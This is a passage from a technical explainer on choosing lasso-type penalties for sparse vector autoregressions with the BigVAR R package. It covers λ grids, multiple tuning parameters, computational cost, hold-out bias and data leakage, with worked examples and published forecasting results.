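The formulas above can overstate λ_max, and then the first few candidates all give the same empty model. One cause is that, for the lasso, *R/BigVARSupportFunctions.R* computes the starting value without subtracting the means from the data, although the model has an intercept by default. In the small example, the uncentred sum for A on its own past is 3 + 0 + 0 + 20 = 23, compared with a true λ_max of 5. With D = 25 and ten points, the grid would start 23, 16.1, 11.2, 7.9, 5.5, 3.8, and the first five candidates would all give the empty model. The error is usually small if the forecaster has already standardised the series, because their means are then near zero.

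The other cause is that some formulas are only upper bounds. Take the penalty that favours short lags and apply it to one series with two lags and coefficients b₁ and b₂:

$$\lambda \left( \sqrt{b_1^2 + b_2^2} + |b_2| \right)$$

The second coefficient appears twice in the penalty, so it can enter the model only if the first one does too. If the two sums are 3 and 4, the package starts the grid at √(9 + 16) = 5, which ignores the extra penalty on b₂. The smallest λ that sets both coefficients to zero is actually 3.125, the solution of 3² + (4 − λ)² = λ². On a ten-point grid whose largest value is 25 times its smallest, the first two candidates, 5 and 3.5, would both give empty models.

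Duplicate empty models waste fits, and they leave fewer points for the range where the choice matters. The package corrects the starting value by bisection, which works because a model that is empty at one penalty is also empty at every larger one:

1. Set the upper limit to the formula's value and the lower limit to zero.
2. Fit the model at the midpoint.
3. If all coefficients are smaller than a tolerance, 0.0001 by default, make the midpoint the new upper limit. Otherwise make it the new lower limit.
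4. Repeat until the limits are within ten tolerances, or 0.001, of each other, and use the upper limit as λ_max.

Starting from 23, the search tries 11.5 and 5.75, which give empty models, then 2.875 and 4.31, which do not, then 5.03, which does. After 15 fits it is within about 0.001 of the correct value, 5. The ten candidates then run from 5 to 0.2 instead of from 23 to 0.92.

Bisection can only lower the starting value, so if the formula gives a value that is too small, every midpoint produces nonzero coefficients and the search converges back to the starting value. For this reason, dividing by α is better than multiplying by it for the lag group with lasso. An uncentred sum could also make the starting value too small if a product of means happened to cancel the strongest relationship.

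The stopping rule also uses an absolute threshold. For daily returns in decimals with a standard deviation of 0.01, sums of products over 250 days are at most about 0.025, so a gap of 0.001 is at least 4% of λ_max. For series with even smaller values, the search may never start. Standardising the data first avoids this.

BigVAR computes the grid once, before the first forecast, from all observations up to T₂, so it doesn't use the hold-out period. With T = 100 and four lags, the grid is based on 62 targets, observations 5 to 66. Some of these observations come after the early forecast origins, but they affect only which penalties are compared, not the coefficients of any fit. The first training fit has 29 rows, so its λ_max is probably about half the grid's, and the first two candidates in the guide's grid would then give empty models at that origin.

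### When the best candidate is at the edge

In the CRAN guide's example, rolling validation picks λ = 0.0276, the last and smallest of the ten candidates. When the best candidate lies inside the grid, its neighbours on both sides have larger errors, so the minimum of the curve lies between them. Here the grid has no smaller candidate, and a smaller penalty could do better still. The guide therefore advises users to run the validation again with a deeper grid whenever the chosen point is on the border.

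Nicholson and colleagues nevertheless accept the edge solution in this case. Their plot of MSFE against λ is very flat at the lower end, and they judge that a deeper grid would probably not improve the forecasts much. The size of the penalty makes this plausible. The three series have an average variance of about 0.08, so the squared values of a predictor add up to about 5 over 62 rows. If the predictors were uncorrelated, a penalty of 0.0276 would move each coefficient by less than 0.006. The model is then close to least squares, which has only 12 slopes to estimate per equation. With a deeper grid, the lasso would move even closer to least squares and its error would level off near the least-squares figure.

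On the hold-out data, the lasso has an MSFE of 0.0373, against 0.0396 for least squares with lags chosen by an information criterion and 0.244 for the past average. On average, 85% of the lasso's coefficients are nonzero. Most of the improvement over the past average comes from using lags, and the penalty lowers the MSFE by about 6% relative to least squares.

The guide repeats the exercise with other depths. With D = 5, the smallest candidate is 0.83, which would shrink each coefficient by roughly 0.17. The curve is still falling steeply at that point, so the guide recommends a deeper grid. With D = 500, the smallest candidate is 0.0083 and the curve levels off, so the guide recommends a shallower grid, because the extra points take time and don't improve the forecasts. The package reports the same index in both cases, even though they call for different responses.

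When there are more coefficients than observations, the error curve is less likely to be flat at the small-penalty end of the grid, because overfitting usually makes the error rise again before the grid ends. If the smallest penalty still has the lowest error, that is a reason to check the data and the choice of training period as well as how far down the grid extends.

If validation picks λ_max, the largest penalty on the grid, the past average has forecast better than every candidate model with lags. A deeper grid does not help in this case, and larger penalties would give the same forecasts. The only grid fault to check for is a starting value that is too low, so that the top candidate still has nonzero coefficients. When several empty models tie for the smallest error, *R/BigVARSupportFunctions.R* selects the smallest of their penalties, which the code comments describe as a guard against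 extremely sparse solutions.

### How deep and how fine

*VARX-L* recommends a depth of 25 and ten points, which Nicholson and colleagues found adequate in most situations. They also found that deeper grids and more points take longer and often do not improve the forecasts. The later guide suggests a depth of 50 and ten points. Both recommendations come from the authors' experience with their own applications. No theorem guarantees that the best penalty lies within a factor of 25 or 50 of λ_max, and the guide's example shows that it can lie outside that range.

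Glmnet, a general-purpose R package for the lasso, tries 100 values by default. Its grid has a depth of 10,000 when there are more observations than predictors and 100 otherwise. Nicholson and colleagues took the idea of a logarithmic grid that starts at λ_max from its authors, but they use far fewer points. This table compares the settings:

| Depth | Points | Factor between neighbours | Largest possible distance to a candidate |
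|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 1.43 | factor of 1.20 |
| 50 | 10 | 1.54 | factor of 1.24 |
| 150 | 10 | 1.74 | factor of 1.32 |
| 500 | 10 | 1.99 | factor of 1.41 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.05 | factor of 1.02 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.10 | factor of 1.05 |

Rolling validation has a reason to use fewer candidates than glmnet, because each candidate must be fitted at every origin. With 33 training forecasts, a hundred candidates take 3,300 fits, compared with 330 for ten. The finer grid would also mean choosing between penalties whose average errors differ by less than the chance variation in 33 forecasts.

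The depth needed depends on how many predictors matter and how strongly. In the constructed example, the five useful predictors have expected sums of 42. Chance variation typically pushes the largest to about 58, so λ_max is less than three times the best penalty, 21, and a depth of 25 is more than enough. In the guide's example, a few series depend strongly on many of their lags, and the best penalty is at least 150 times smaller than λ_max. A grid with a depth of 25 would have stopped at 0.166, before reaching it.

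Deepening the grid without adding points makes it coarser, as the table shows. To keep the factor between neighboring penalties at 1.43 while going from a depth of 25 to 150, the grid needs 15 points instead of 10. It takes less computation to run 10 points first, find where the error is smallest, and then place a second set of candidates around that value. BigVAR accepts a user-supplied list of penalties, which must follow the package's summed-loss convention.

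## What if there is more than one penalty, and what does the search cost?

Rolling validation refits the model many times, and a second tuning parameter multiplies the number of refits. With n candidate penalties, the training period takes n fits at each of its origins, and the hold-out period takes one fit per origin:

$$\text{fits} = n\,(T_2 - T_1) + (T - T_2)$$

If the forecaster also tries ten values of a second parameter, every pair of values needs its own fits. With T = 100, the counts are:

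| Search | Candidates | Training fits | Hold-out fits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ only | 10 | 330 | 34 | 364 |
| λ and a second parameter | 100 | 3,300 | 34 | 3,334 |
| λ and two more parameters | 1,000 | 33,000 | 34 | 33,034 |

Larger models take longer to fit. One pass of the lasso algorithm visits all k²p coefficients and sums over every date for each one, so doubling the number of series makes a pass take about four times as long. The US application described earlier needed 660 training fits and 60 hold-out fits of a model with 3,200 coefficients. A second penalty parameter with ten values would have raised the total number of fits from 720 to 6,660.

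A wider search is also more likely to fit noise. Suppose that all candidates forecast equally well, and that chance moves each one's MSFE in the training period by about 2%, independently of the others. On average, the smallest of ten errors will be about 3% below the true value, and the smallest of 100 about 5% below it. The effect is smaller in practice because neighbouring candidates make similar forecasts. Fitting noise does no harm when the candidates are equally good, but a wide search usually includes some poor ones, and the search can select one of those by chance.

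### Mixing a group penalty with the lasso

A forecaster can tune the mixing weight α, the lasso's share in a combined penalty, as well as λ. For lag groups, the penalty is

$$\lambda\Big[(1-\alpha)\,k\sum_{\ell=1}^{p}\lVert \Phi^{(\ell)}\rVert + \alpha\sum_{\ell=1}^{p}\sum_{i,j}|\Phi^{(\ell)}_{ij}|\Big]$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. At α = 0 this is the pure lag-group penalty, and at α = 1 it is the lasso.

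To see what α does, take one block of four coefficients whose least-squares values are −1, −3, 5 and −1. Let the predictors be uncorrelated, with squared values that sum to one, and absorb the group's size weight into λ as before. The solution first moves every coefficient toward zero by αλ, stopping at zero, and then shrinks the whole block by a common factor that removes (1 − α)λ from its length. With λ = 3 the results are:

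| α | Coefficients |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5, −1.5, 2.5, −0.5 |
| 1/3 | 0, −1.11, 2.21, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 2, 0 |

With k = 20 series, the default α of 1/(k + 1) gives the lasso a share of about 0.05. In the US application of Nicholson and colleagues, at a horizon of one quarter, adding this small lasso share to the lag-group penalty raised the proportion of zero coefficients from 23% to 67% and lowered the MSFE relative to the past average from 0.87 to 0.82. The same change to the own/other penalty raised the proportion of zeros from 30% to 71% but left the relative MSFE almost unchanged, at 0.78.

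Their simulations give an idea of how much a better α could gain. They generated five series that also depend on five outside series, with four lags and 100 observations, and repeated each scenario 100 times. The mixed penalty used the default α, which is 1/6 here. These are the average hold-out errors in four of the six scenarios, with standard errors of about 0.001:

| True nonzero coefficients | Lag group (α = 0) | Mixed (α = 1/6) | Lasso (α = 1) |
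|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | 0.0755 | 0.0724 | 0.0645 |
| All those at lag 4 | 0.0709 | 0.0739 | 0.0786 |
| Some of those at lags 1 and 4 | 0.0696 | 0.0677 | 0.0665 |
| All | 0.0731 | 0.0747 | 0.0780 |

In all four scenarios in the table, the default's error fell between those of the two extremes. In another scenario, where each series depended on its own past but not on the past of the other modelled series, the default did worse than both, with an error of 0.0729 against 0.0720 for the lag group and 0.0669 for the lasso. A search that included α = 0 and α = 1 and always picked the better one would have lowered the error by 11% in the table's first scenario and by 2% to 4% in the other three. With only about 33 training forecasts, a real search would sometimes choose wrongly and lose part of that gain.

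Nicholson and colleagues searched jointly over α and λ on the four US series mentioned earlier (consumer prices, the federal funds rate, output and the money supply). They tried ten values of α, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, with ten values of λ for each, over the same training period of 1985 to 2005. This takes about 8,000 training fits, compared with about 800 for a single α. The selected α was 0.22 for the lag-group version and 0.33 for the own/other version, against a default of 0.20. The hold-out errors were 4.71 and 4.67, respectively.

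They conclude that the default suits the lag-group version and that the own/other version may need slightly more sparsity. The candidates are 0.11 apart, so 0.22 is the grid point closest to 0.20. They do not report the error at the default, so the example does not show whether the 7,200 extra fits improved the forecasts. The gap between 4.71 and 4.67 is less than 1%, and it reflects different groups as well as a different α. On the same data and split, a penalty that favours short lags and has only λ to tune had an error of 4.55, while forecasting with the past average gave 5.29.

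They also suggest using the chosen α as a diagnostic. A value near zero would indicate that whole groups of coefficients matter together, while a value near one would indicate that the nonzero coefficients follow no group pattern. This works only if the training error changes clearly with α. If the error barely changes, the chosen value mostly reflects chance.

### Heavier penalties on distant lags

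Recent values usually help a forecast more than old ones. The lag-weighted lasso therefore multiplies the penalty λ at lag ℓ by ℓ^γ, where the decay exponent γ is a second tuning parameter. At γ = 0, all lags have the same penalty. With λ = 12 and γ = 1, the penalty is 12 at lag 1 and 48 at lag 4. In BigVAR, γ lies between 0 and 1 and is chosen jointly with λ by rolling validation.

A decay exponent lets the forecaster include many lags while limiting how much the longer ones fit noise, but it can also suppress a real seasonal effect. Suppose a quarterly series depends on its value a year ago (lag 4), and this predictor has S = 30 and squared values that sum to 100. With λ = 12, soft-thresholding gives a coefficient of 0.18 at γ = 0, 0.06 at γ = 0.5, and zero at γ = 1. A joint search can choose a small γ for such data, but the same exponent applies to all lags, so it can't penalise lag 4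 less than lags 2 and 3.

Each γ also needs its own grid of λ, because the starting value, λ_max, becomes the largest |S|/ℓ^γ over all lags ℓ and pairs of series. If the largest |S| is 50 at lag 1 and 100 at lag 4, λ_max is 100 at γ = 0 and 50 at γ = 1. Starting the grid at 100 for γ = 1 would waste the first candidates on empty models.

Song and Bickel use the same kind of weight but limit the search to save computing time. They fix the exponent at 1 or 2, try widely spaced values of the other penalties, and then search a finer grid around the best ones. For two penalties, a 4 × 4 grid followed by another 4 × 4 grid needs 32 candidates, compared with 100 for a full 10 × 10 grid. This search can miss the best region if the error has more than one local minimum.

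Increasing the number of lags from one to 25 changed their forecast errors, measured relative to a random walk with drift, by less than 0.002 for employment, consumer prices and the federal funds rate at every horizon. They credit the lag weights for this stability. The result suggests that the weights kept the 24 extra lags from making the forecasts worse, but it does not show that those lags, or a carefully tuned exponent, improved them.

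The penalty that favours short lags, described earlier, leaves only λ to tune. Nicholson and colleagues build it from nested groups, which discourage distant lags without a decay exponent. They object to the exponent because it adds a dimension to the search and because the forecaster has to choose the form of the decay by judgement. The nested penalty also lets each pair of series have its own longest lag. The penalty with an error of 4.55 in the four-series example is of this type.

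### A separate penalty for each series

Some series depend strongly on the past and others barely at all, so one λ may be too large for the first kind and too small for the second. The lasso splits into one regression per series, so the λ chosen for one series doesn't affect the coefficients of another. The forecaster can therefore choose a separate λ for each series without searching all 10²⁰ combinations of ten candidates for 20 series. It is enough to make the same 330 training fits as before, record the squared errors for each series separately, and pick the best λ for each.

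Each series can also have its own λ_max, so a single strong relationship no longer sets the largest penalty in every series' grid. The shortcut does not work for lag groups, which tie the equations together. The March 2026 BigVAR manual by Nicholson and colleagues lists separate penalties as an option that is off by default.

Giving each series its own penalty may improve forecasts only slightly. In the constructed example from the first section, one series has five useful predictors and does best near λ = 21, with an error of 1.10. If we add a second series that none of the 80 predictors helps to forecast, its best penalty is λ_max, with an error of 1.00, but its error at λ = 21 is only 1.02. Separate penalties would therefore lower the combined error by about 1%. The benefit grows when one series needs a very small penalty, as in the BigVAR guide's example, where the best λ was at least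 150 times smaller than λ_max.

However, a separate λ for each series is chosen from fewer errors. With 20 series and 33 training forecasts per series, a shared λ is chosen from 660 squared errors and a separate one from 33. The errors of different series at the same date are often related, so the 660 errors carry less information than 660 independent ones, but still more than the 33 from a single series.

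Song and Bickel give each series one penalty for its own lags and another for the lags of other series. With 131 series, this makes 262 penalties, plus the lag exponent. For a fixed exponent, each series' two penalties can be searched separately, so a 10 × 10 grid requires 100 fits of each equation per origin. Each fit can run as an ordinary lasso. To make a predictor's penalty three times as heavy, the forecaster divides the predictor by three, fits the lasso with a common λ, and divides the resulting coefficient by three. The same rescaling handles the lag weights.

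The paper compares three versions of its method and recommends the one with separate penalties for each series, mainly because it tunes each forecast individually. Estimating all the equations together with a group penalty is faster and has a sharper theoretical error bound, but the paper describes its assumptions as too strong for economic data. It also argues that computing time matters less because monthly data require at most one update a month.

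One month ahead, Song and Bickel's errors relative to the random walk were 0.33 for employment, 0.36 for consumer prices and 0.43 for the federal funds rate. The large Bayesian model of Bańbura, Giannone and Reichlin, which uses one shrinkage parameter for all series, had errors of 0.46, 0.50 and 0.75. Three months ahead, the Bayesian model was better for employment and prices, with errors of 0.38 and 0.40 against 0.52 and 0.50. Song and Bickel attribute their advantage to the separate penalties, but the two methods differ in many other ways. The lack of a separate hold-out period also favours a method with hundreds of penalties over one with a single penalty, although each series had about 400 monthly forecasts to tune on.

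### Making the refits cheaper

Consecutive fits in rolling validation solve nearly the same problem because their data differ by one observation. Nicholson and colleagues therefore start each fit from the solution at the previous origin (a warm start). They write that this substantially reduces computation time but give no timings.

Starting the lasso algorithm from a previous solution can reduce the number of cycles it takes. For example, if two standardised predictors have a correlation of 0.9 and both stay in the model, each cycle multiplies the remaining error in the second coefficient by 0.9² = 0.81. If the solution for that coefficient is 0.3, the algorithm takes 38 cycles to get within 0.0001 of it when starting from zero, and 22 when starting from a previous solution that is off by 0.01.

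Every local minimum of the lasso objective is also a global minimum, so a warm start affects how fast the algorithm runs but not the solution it reaches, apart from differences within the stopping tolerance. But the SCAD and MCP objectives can have several local minima, so the starting point may determine which one the algorithm finds.

Warm starts require the origins to run in order, so the origins cannot run in parallel. A joint search can still combine warm starts with parallel processing by giving each value of α or γ its own processor, which moves through the origins in order. Forecasters who write their own validation loop can pass a starting coefficient matrix to BigVAR's function for fitting a single model.

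Skipping coefficients that are zero also reduces computation. The algorithm makes one full pass, then updates only the nonzero coefficients until they settle, and then makes another full pass to check whether any others should become nonzero. Nicholson and colleagues use this "active-set" method for their group penalties. Suppose a fit takes two full passes and 20 short ones. A lasso with 3,200 coefficients and 91% zeros, as in the US application, would need about 12,000 updates, compared with 70,000 if all 22 passes were full. Under the lag-group penalty, only 23% of the coefficients were zero, so the method would save only about a fifth of the updates.

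The mixed penalties require an extra computation, because the algorithm takes gradient steps whose length depends on the largest eigenvalue of the predictors' cross-product matrix. The program finds this eigenvalue by repeated multiplication. Nicholson and colleagues store the matching eigenvector and start the multiplication from it at the next origin, where the matrix has barely changed.

A forecaster can also refit less often. With T = 100 and a refit at every third origin, the training period needs 11 refits per candidate instead of 33, or 110 in total instead of 330. Between refits, the coefficients are out of date, but the forecasts still use the latest observations as predictors. At origin 35, for example, the model would use coefficients estimated from observations 1 to 33 and the values observed up to 35. No future data enter the forecast, so the validation is still out of sample.

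With less frequent refitting, the coefficients ignore up to two recent observations, about 6% of the data at origin 35 and 3% at origin 65. With 1,000 daily observations, refitting every 20 days would reduce the number of fits by 95% but leave out up to 19 observations, about 5% of the data early in the training period and 3% at its end. Refitting less often is riskier when the series is short or its behaviour is changing, because the newest observations matter most in those cases. The forecaster should use the same refitting schedule for the final forecasts, since validation measures how well λ works with coefficients of that age.

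## What does the hold-out period show?

The hold-out period shows how accurate the tuned model is. The training period can't show this, because the forecaster chose λ for its low error there, and that error is low partly because the penalty is good and partly because of luck.

### Why the winning error is too low

Suppose penalty A has a true MSFE of 1.00 and penalty B has 1.05. Over a short training period, chance moves each measured error up or down by 0.10, independently and with equal probability. Four outcomes are then equally likely:

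| Measured error, A | Measured error, B | Winner | Winner's measured error | Winner's true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | A | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 1.15 | A | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1.10 | 0.95 | B | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 1.10 | 1.15 | A | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Average | | | 0.9625 | 1.0125 |

Each penalty's measured error is right on average, but the chosen penalty's is 0.05 too low, because a penalty is more likely to be chosen when chance has lowered its measured error. Picking the wrong penalty in one case out of four has a much smaller effect, raising the error by about 0.01.

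The same bias appears with any number of candidates. If $m_i$ is the measured error of candidate i, then

$$E\big[\min_i m_i\big] \;\le\; \min_i E[m_i]$$

because the smallest of several numbers is never larger than any one of them. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) compares these two quantities to explain why the best configuration's validation error is optimistic. The remedy it describes is to split the data into parts for fitting, tuning and estimation, as rolling validation does.

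For a single λ on a ten-point grid, the bias in the minimum cross-validation error is usually a few percent, but it can be much larger in other problems. In *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation* (2009), Tibshirani and Tibshirani estimate this bias from each validation group's error curve. In one of their examples, the minimum error is 0.047 and the estimated bias is 0.027, so the corrected error is 0.074.

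*Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024), a textbook, calls it a common mistake to report the lowest validation error as the error of the tuned method. Choosing λ is part of that method, so a fair test has to run the whole procedure, both fitting and choosing λ, on data it has not used. Only one λ remains in the hold-out period, so the error measured there is not a minimum over several candidates.

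The hold-out error can still differ from the training error for reasons unrelated to selection. Nicholson and colleagues report a training MSFE of 1.881 for the penalty that favours short lags on the four US series, far below the hold-out figure of 4.55 given earlier. Selection among ten penalties can't explain a gap of that size. The training forecasts covered the calm years from 1985 to 2005, while the hold-out period included the 2008 financial crisis. On the same hold-out data, least squares with lags chosen by Akaike's criterion (AIC) had an error of 4.879.

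In the simulated example in the BigVAR guide on CRAN, the error instead fell from 0.045 in training to 0.0373 in the hold-out period, partly because the later fits had more data. Each equation has 13 coefficients, counting the intercept, and the fits averaged about 45 rows in training and 78 in the hold-out period. By the formula in the first section, the extra rows alone should lower the error by about 10%. Because the two periods can differ in ways like this, forecasters judge a model by comparing it with benchmarks on the same hold-out dates.

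### The test on US macroeconomic data

The main published test is the US application in *VARX-L* described earlier, which covers 195 quarters and has 20 target series and 3,200 coefficients. Nicholson and colleagues took the series from a data set that James Stock and Mark Watson built and Gary Koop later amended. The targets included output, consumer prices, the federal funds rate, consumption, housing and exchange rates.

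They transformed the series to remove trends before fitting any model. For the hold-out period, late 1992 to late 2007, the table gives each method's hold-out MSFE divided by that of forecasting the past average:

| Method | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Own/other penalty | 0.777 | 0.958 |
| Own/other with lasso | 0.782 | 0.959 |
| Lasso | 0.806 | 0.967 |
| Lag group with lasso | 0.821 | 0.970 |
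| Endogenous-first | 0.853 | 0.975 |
| Lag group | 0.875 | 0.980 |
| Bayesian VAR | 0.941 | 0.977 |
| Least squares, lags by BIC | 0.946 | 1.160 |
| Factor model | 0.990 | 0.982 |
| Past average | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Random walk | 1.991 | 1.871 |
| Least squares, lags by AIC | 5.022 | 7.836 |

BIC is the Bayesian information criterion. The factor model summarises all the series by a few common components, and the random walk uses the latest value as its forecast.

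One quarter ahead, all six sparse penalties beat all the benchmarks. The own/other penalty's error was 22% lower than that of the past average, 18% lower than BIC's and 17% lower than the Bayesian VAR's. The targets are hard to forecast from their own latest values. If a series has correlation r between neighbouring quarters, a random walk's error is about 2(1 − r) times that of the average. The random walk's ratio of 1.99 therefore implies that r is close to zero across the 20 series taken together, though positive correlations in some series may cancel out negative ones in others.

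Four quarters ahead, the sparse models were only 2% to 4% better than the past average, and the Bayesian VAR did slightly better than the lag-group penalty. The own/other penalty, like the lasso, gave sparser models at this horizon, with 70% of the coefficients at zero instead of 30%.

Nicholson and colleagues also forecast 40 US series with 128 others as predictors, using a model with 26,880 coefficients. One quarter ahead, the ratio was 0.759 for the own/other penalty, 0.781 for the lasso and 0.906 for the Bayesian VAR, while BIC matched the past average. Four quarters ahead, the lag group with lasso was best at 0.958, the Bayesian VAR was second at 0.965, and the lasso had a ratio of 0.982.

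Their third application has only four targets, all Canadian: the money supply, industrial production, output and the exchange rate with the US dollar. Twenty US series serve as predictors. One quarter ahead, the six penalties had ratios between 0.827 and 0.845, against 0.879 for BIC and 1.006 for the Bayesian VAR. They also ran five of the penalties without the US series, and all five did slightly worse. The lasso's ratio, for instance, rose from 0.841 to 0.847.

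The benchmark in the denominator affects how impressive such ratios look. When Nicholson and colleagues left the 20 US series untransformed, trends included, they shrank the coefficients toward a random walk instead of toward zero. One quarter ahead, the lasso's error was then 0.817 times that of the random walk, while the past average's error was 11.3 times that of the random walk. Measured against the past average, the same lasso forecasts would have a ratio of 0.07.

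### Differences that chance could explain

A hold-out error is also an average of a limited number of forecasts. In *BigVAR*, Nicholson and colleagues simulated 100 histories of eight series with 200 observations each and scored the lasso on the last third of each history. Its average MSFE was 2.453 with a standard error of 0.019. This implies that the MSFE typically varies by about 0.19, or 8%, from one history to another, and a real application has only one history.

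Differences between two models on the same dates are less noisy, because a surprising quarter hurts both. Nicholson and colleagues therefore apply the model confidence set, a procedure that Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason published in 2011. It works as follows:

1. At each hold-out date, add up each model's squared errors over the target series and take the difference for every pair of models.
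2. Divide each pair's average difference by its standard error, which comes from resampling blocks of consecutive dates. Blocks preserve the dependence between neighbouring errors.
3. Compare the largest of these ratios, ignoring signs, with the values that resampling produces when all models are equally accurate.
4. If the ratio is too large to be chance, remove the worst model and repeat with the others. Otherwise stop.

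The models that remain form the set. Nicholson and colleagues used 5,000 resamples and a significance level of 15%, so in large samples the set should contain the best model at least 85% of the time. A stricter level, such as 5%, would remove fewer models.

| Application | Set at one quarter | Set at four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 20 US series | Own/other; own/other with lasso | Own/other; own/other with lasso |
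| 40 US series | Own/other; own/other with lasso | Own/other; own/other with lasso; lag group with lasso; endogenous-first; Bayesian VAR |
| 4 Canadian series | Lag group with lasso | Lasso; lag group with lasso; own/other |

The plain lasso is in only one of the six sets, and least squares is in none. This is evidence that the sparse models' advantage over least squares is not due to chance, and that grouping coefficients helps with these data. With 40 US series and forecasts four quarters ahead, however, the test could not distinguish the Bayesian VAR from the best sparse models.

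A model can drop out of the set while one with a higher average error stays in. With 40 US series at one quarter, the own/other penalty with lasso stayed in with a ratio of 0.792, while the plain lasso dropped out with 0.781. The division by the standard error probably explains this, because a model that loses by a small but steady margin is easier to reject than one that loses by a larger, more erratic margin.

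### Why the test says little about the tuning rule

These results support the claim that sparse VARs with a tuned λ forecast better than the benchmarks, clearly at one quarter and slightly at four. They don't show that rolling validation chooses λ better than another rule would, because Nicholson and colleagues chose λ the same way for every sparse model. The least-squares benchmarks have no λ, so the gap between 0.777 and 0.946 combines the effects of shrinkage and tuning. A test of the tuning rule would keep the penalty, data and dates the same and change only the rule for choosing λ.

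Even the comparison with the Bayesian VAR, which also used rolling validation, depends on the candidate values tested. In *R/BigVARSupportFunctions.R*, the lasso's grid starts at a value computed from the data, but the Bayesian model's candidates always range from √(kp) to 5√(kp). If the best value lies outside this range, the Bayesian model looks worse than it could.

The simulations in *VARX-L* give some reason to suspect this, if the paper used similar candidates. When a random tenth of the coefficients were nonzero, the Bayesian VAR's error was 0.368, against 0.104 for least squares with AIC and 0.065 for the lasso. Nicholson and colleagues attribute this to the Bayesian VAR's inability to select variables or lags. But a Bayesian VAR with a very weak prior is nearly the same as least squares with all the lags, so a wide enough range of candidates should have brought its error much closer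 to AIC's.

The evidence for an advantage over least squares is stronger. In the simulation where every coefficient was nonzero, which should favour the other methods, the sparse models had errors of 0.073 to 0.078, compared with 0.115 for the Bayesian VAR, 0.116 for BIC and 0.121 for AIC.

### How information leaks from the hold-out

All this assumes that nothing from the hold-out period influenced earlier decisions. Such influence is called data leakage, and it can happen before the first model is fitted.

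In both *VARX-L* and *BigVAR*, Nicholson and colleagues describe standardising each series before estimation, without limiting the calculation to early data. Subtracting the whole-series mean does no harm, since the unpenalised intercept absorbs any constant, but dividing by the whole-series standard deviation changes the strength of the penalty.

If a series has a standard deviation of 1 up to T₂ and 2 afterwards, its standard deviation over the whole series is √2, or about 1.41. Dividing by 1.41 halves the series' squared errors in the training period, so the series has half as much influence on the choice of λ. It also halves the sum S for the series' own lags, which has the same effect as doubling λ for those coefficients. The model therefore shrinks these coefficients more because of a later rise in volatility that a forecaster at T₂ could not have known about.

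If volatility is stable, the leak is small. With independent normal data, a standard deviation estimated from 65 observations is typically off by about 9%, and one from 195 observations by about 5%. Both errors are small compared with the factor of 1.43 between neighbouring penalties on a ten-point grid of depth 25. Least-squares forecasts don't depend on units, so any benefit from the leak goes to the penalised models. The leak is unlikely to account for the 18% gap to BIC, but it could affect gaps of 1% between penalties.

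The BigVAR guide on CRAN avoids this leak by standardising the four US series with early data only. It does not report the resulting errors, so it does not show how much the leak matters.

BigVAR builds its grid without hold-out data, but a forecaster who writes a separate routine can easily let that data in by computing λ_max from the whole series, as the guide's example of a custom routine does. With summed squared errors, λ_max grows roughly in proportion to the number of rows, so using 195 rows instead of 130 raises the grid by a factor of 1.5, or about one step. The harm is slight because the forecaster still uses the training errors to choose among the candidates. Trying several grid depths and keeping the one with the lowest hold-out error is a worse leak, because the forecaster is then indirectly using the hold-out period to choose λ.

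**Choosing the penalty structure.** *VARX-L* introduces this leak by recommending that users fit several structures and select the one with "the best out of sample forecasting performance". This is a sensible way to find a good structure, but the selected structure's hold-out error is the smallest of six, so it is biased for the same reason as the training error. If the six structures were equally good, with the 2% chance variation assumed in the previous section, the smallest error would be about 2.5% too low on average. The own/other penalty's 22% gain over the past average would remain after such a correction, but its lead of less than 1% over the own/other penalty with lasso is too small to interpret.

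Small modelling decisions leak hold-out information in the same way. In *BigVAR*, Nicholson and colleagues tried shrinking the money supply toward a random walk because it looked persistent. The hold-out MSFE rose 0.4%, from 4.552 to 4.569, and they concluded that the change degraded the forecasts. Rejecting the option on that basis makes the hold-out period part of the tuning.

Choosing the structure by training error avoids this problem but favors structures with more tuning settings, because a wider search fits more noise. *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error* (2018) asks whether a method with five tuning parameters and a validation error of 0.06 is really better than one with a single parameter and an error of 0.10. Among sparse VARs, a mixed penalty with 100 pairs of α and λ has the same unfair advantage over a lasso with ten values of λ.

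*Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) studies the leak that occurs when forecasters cut a series into overlapping windows before splitting it, which puts future values in the training windows. It measures the effect as the relative change in error between a clean and a leaky version of the same set-up, a check that works for any of the leaks described here. In a VAR, forecasters can safely build the table of lagged values once for the whole series, as long as each fit uses only rows whose targets they have already observed.

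Statistical agencies revise output and other series for years after first publishing them, and seasonal adjustment often uses later observations to adjust earlier ones. A data set compiled later therefore contains information that forecasters did not have at the time. This affects all the models in a comparison, though not necessarily equally. Only data sets that preserve the figures as first published avoid this problem.

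### Keeping a final test clean

Setting aside more data is the surest protection against selecting on the hold-out. The BigVAR guide on CRAN simulates 500 observations of three series and sets aside the last 250. It compares ten penalty structures and two least-squares benchmarks on the first 250, with cuts at 83 and 166, which leaves 84 forecasts for the comparison. The model confidence set contains only the own/other and lag-group penalties, whose errors differ by 1.5%. The guide predicted that these structures would do best, given how the data were generated.

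The other 250 observations can still be used for an unbiased test of the chosen structure, but the guide does not include one. Few economic series are long enough that half their observations can be held out.

Nested validation makes better use of the data. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes an inner loop that makes every choice, including the type of model, and an outer loop that scores the whole procedure. For a time series, the outer loop can move through the hold-out origins. At each origin, the forecaster chooses the structure and λ again using only the data up to that point, then forecasts the next observation. BigVAR has an option to choose λ again after every hold-out forecast, but the option does not update the structure.

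The resulting error describes the procedure rather than one fixed model, since the chosen structure may change from one origin to the next. With 34 hold-out origins, six structures and ten penalties, repeating the full search at every origin would take 2,040 training runs, each with dozens of refits. Storing the earlier forecast errors avoids most of this computation, because moving the origin forward by one adds only one new forecast per candidate.

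## Would ordinary cross-validation do as well?

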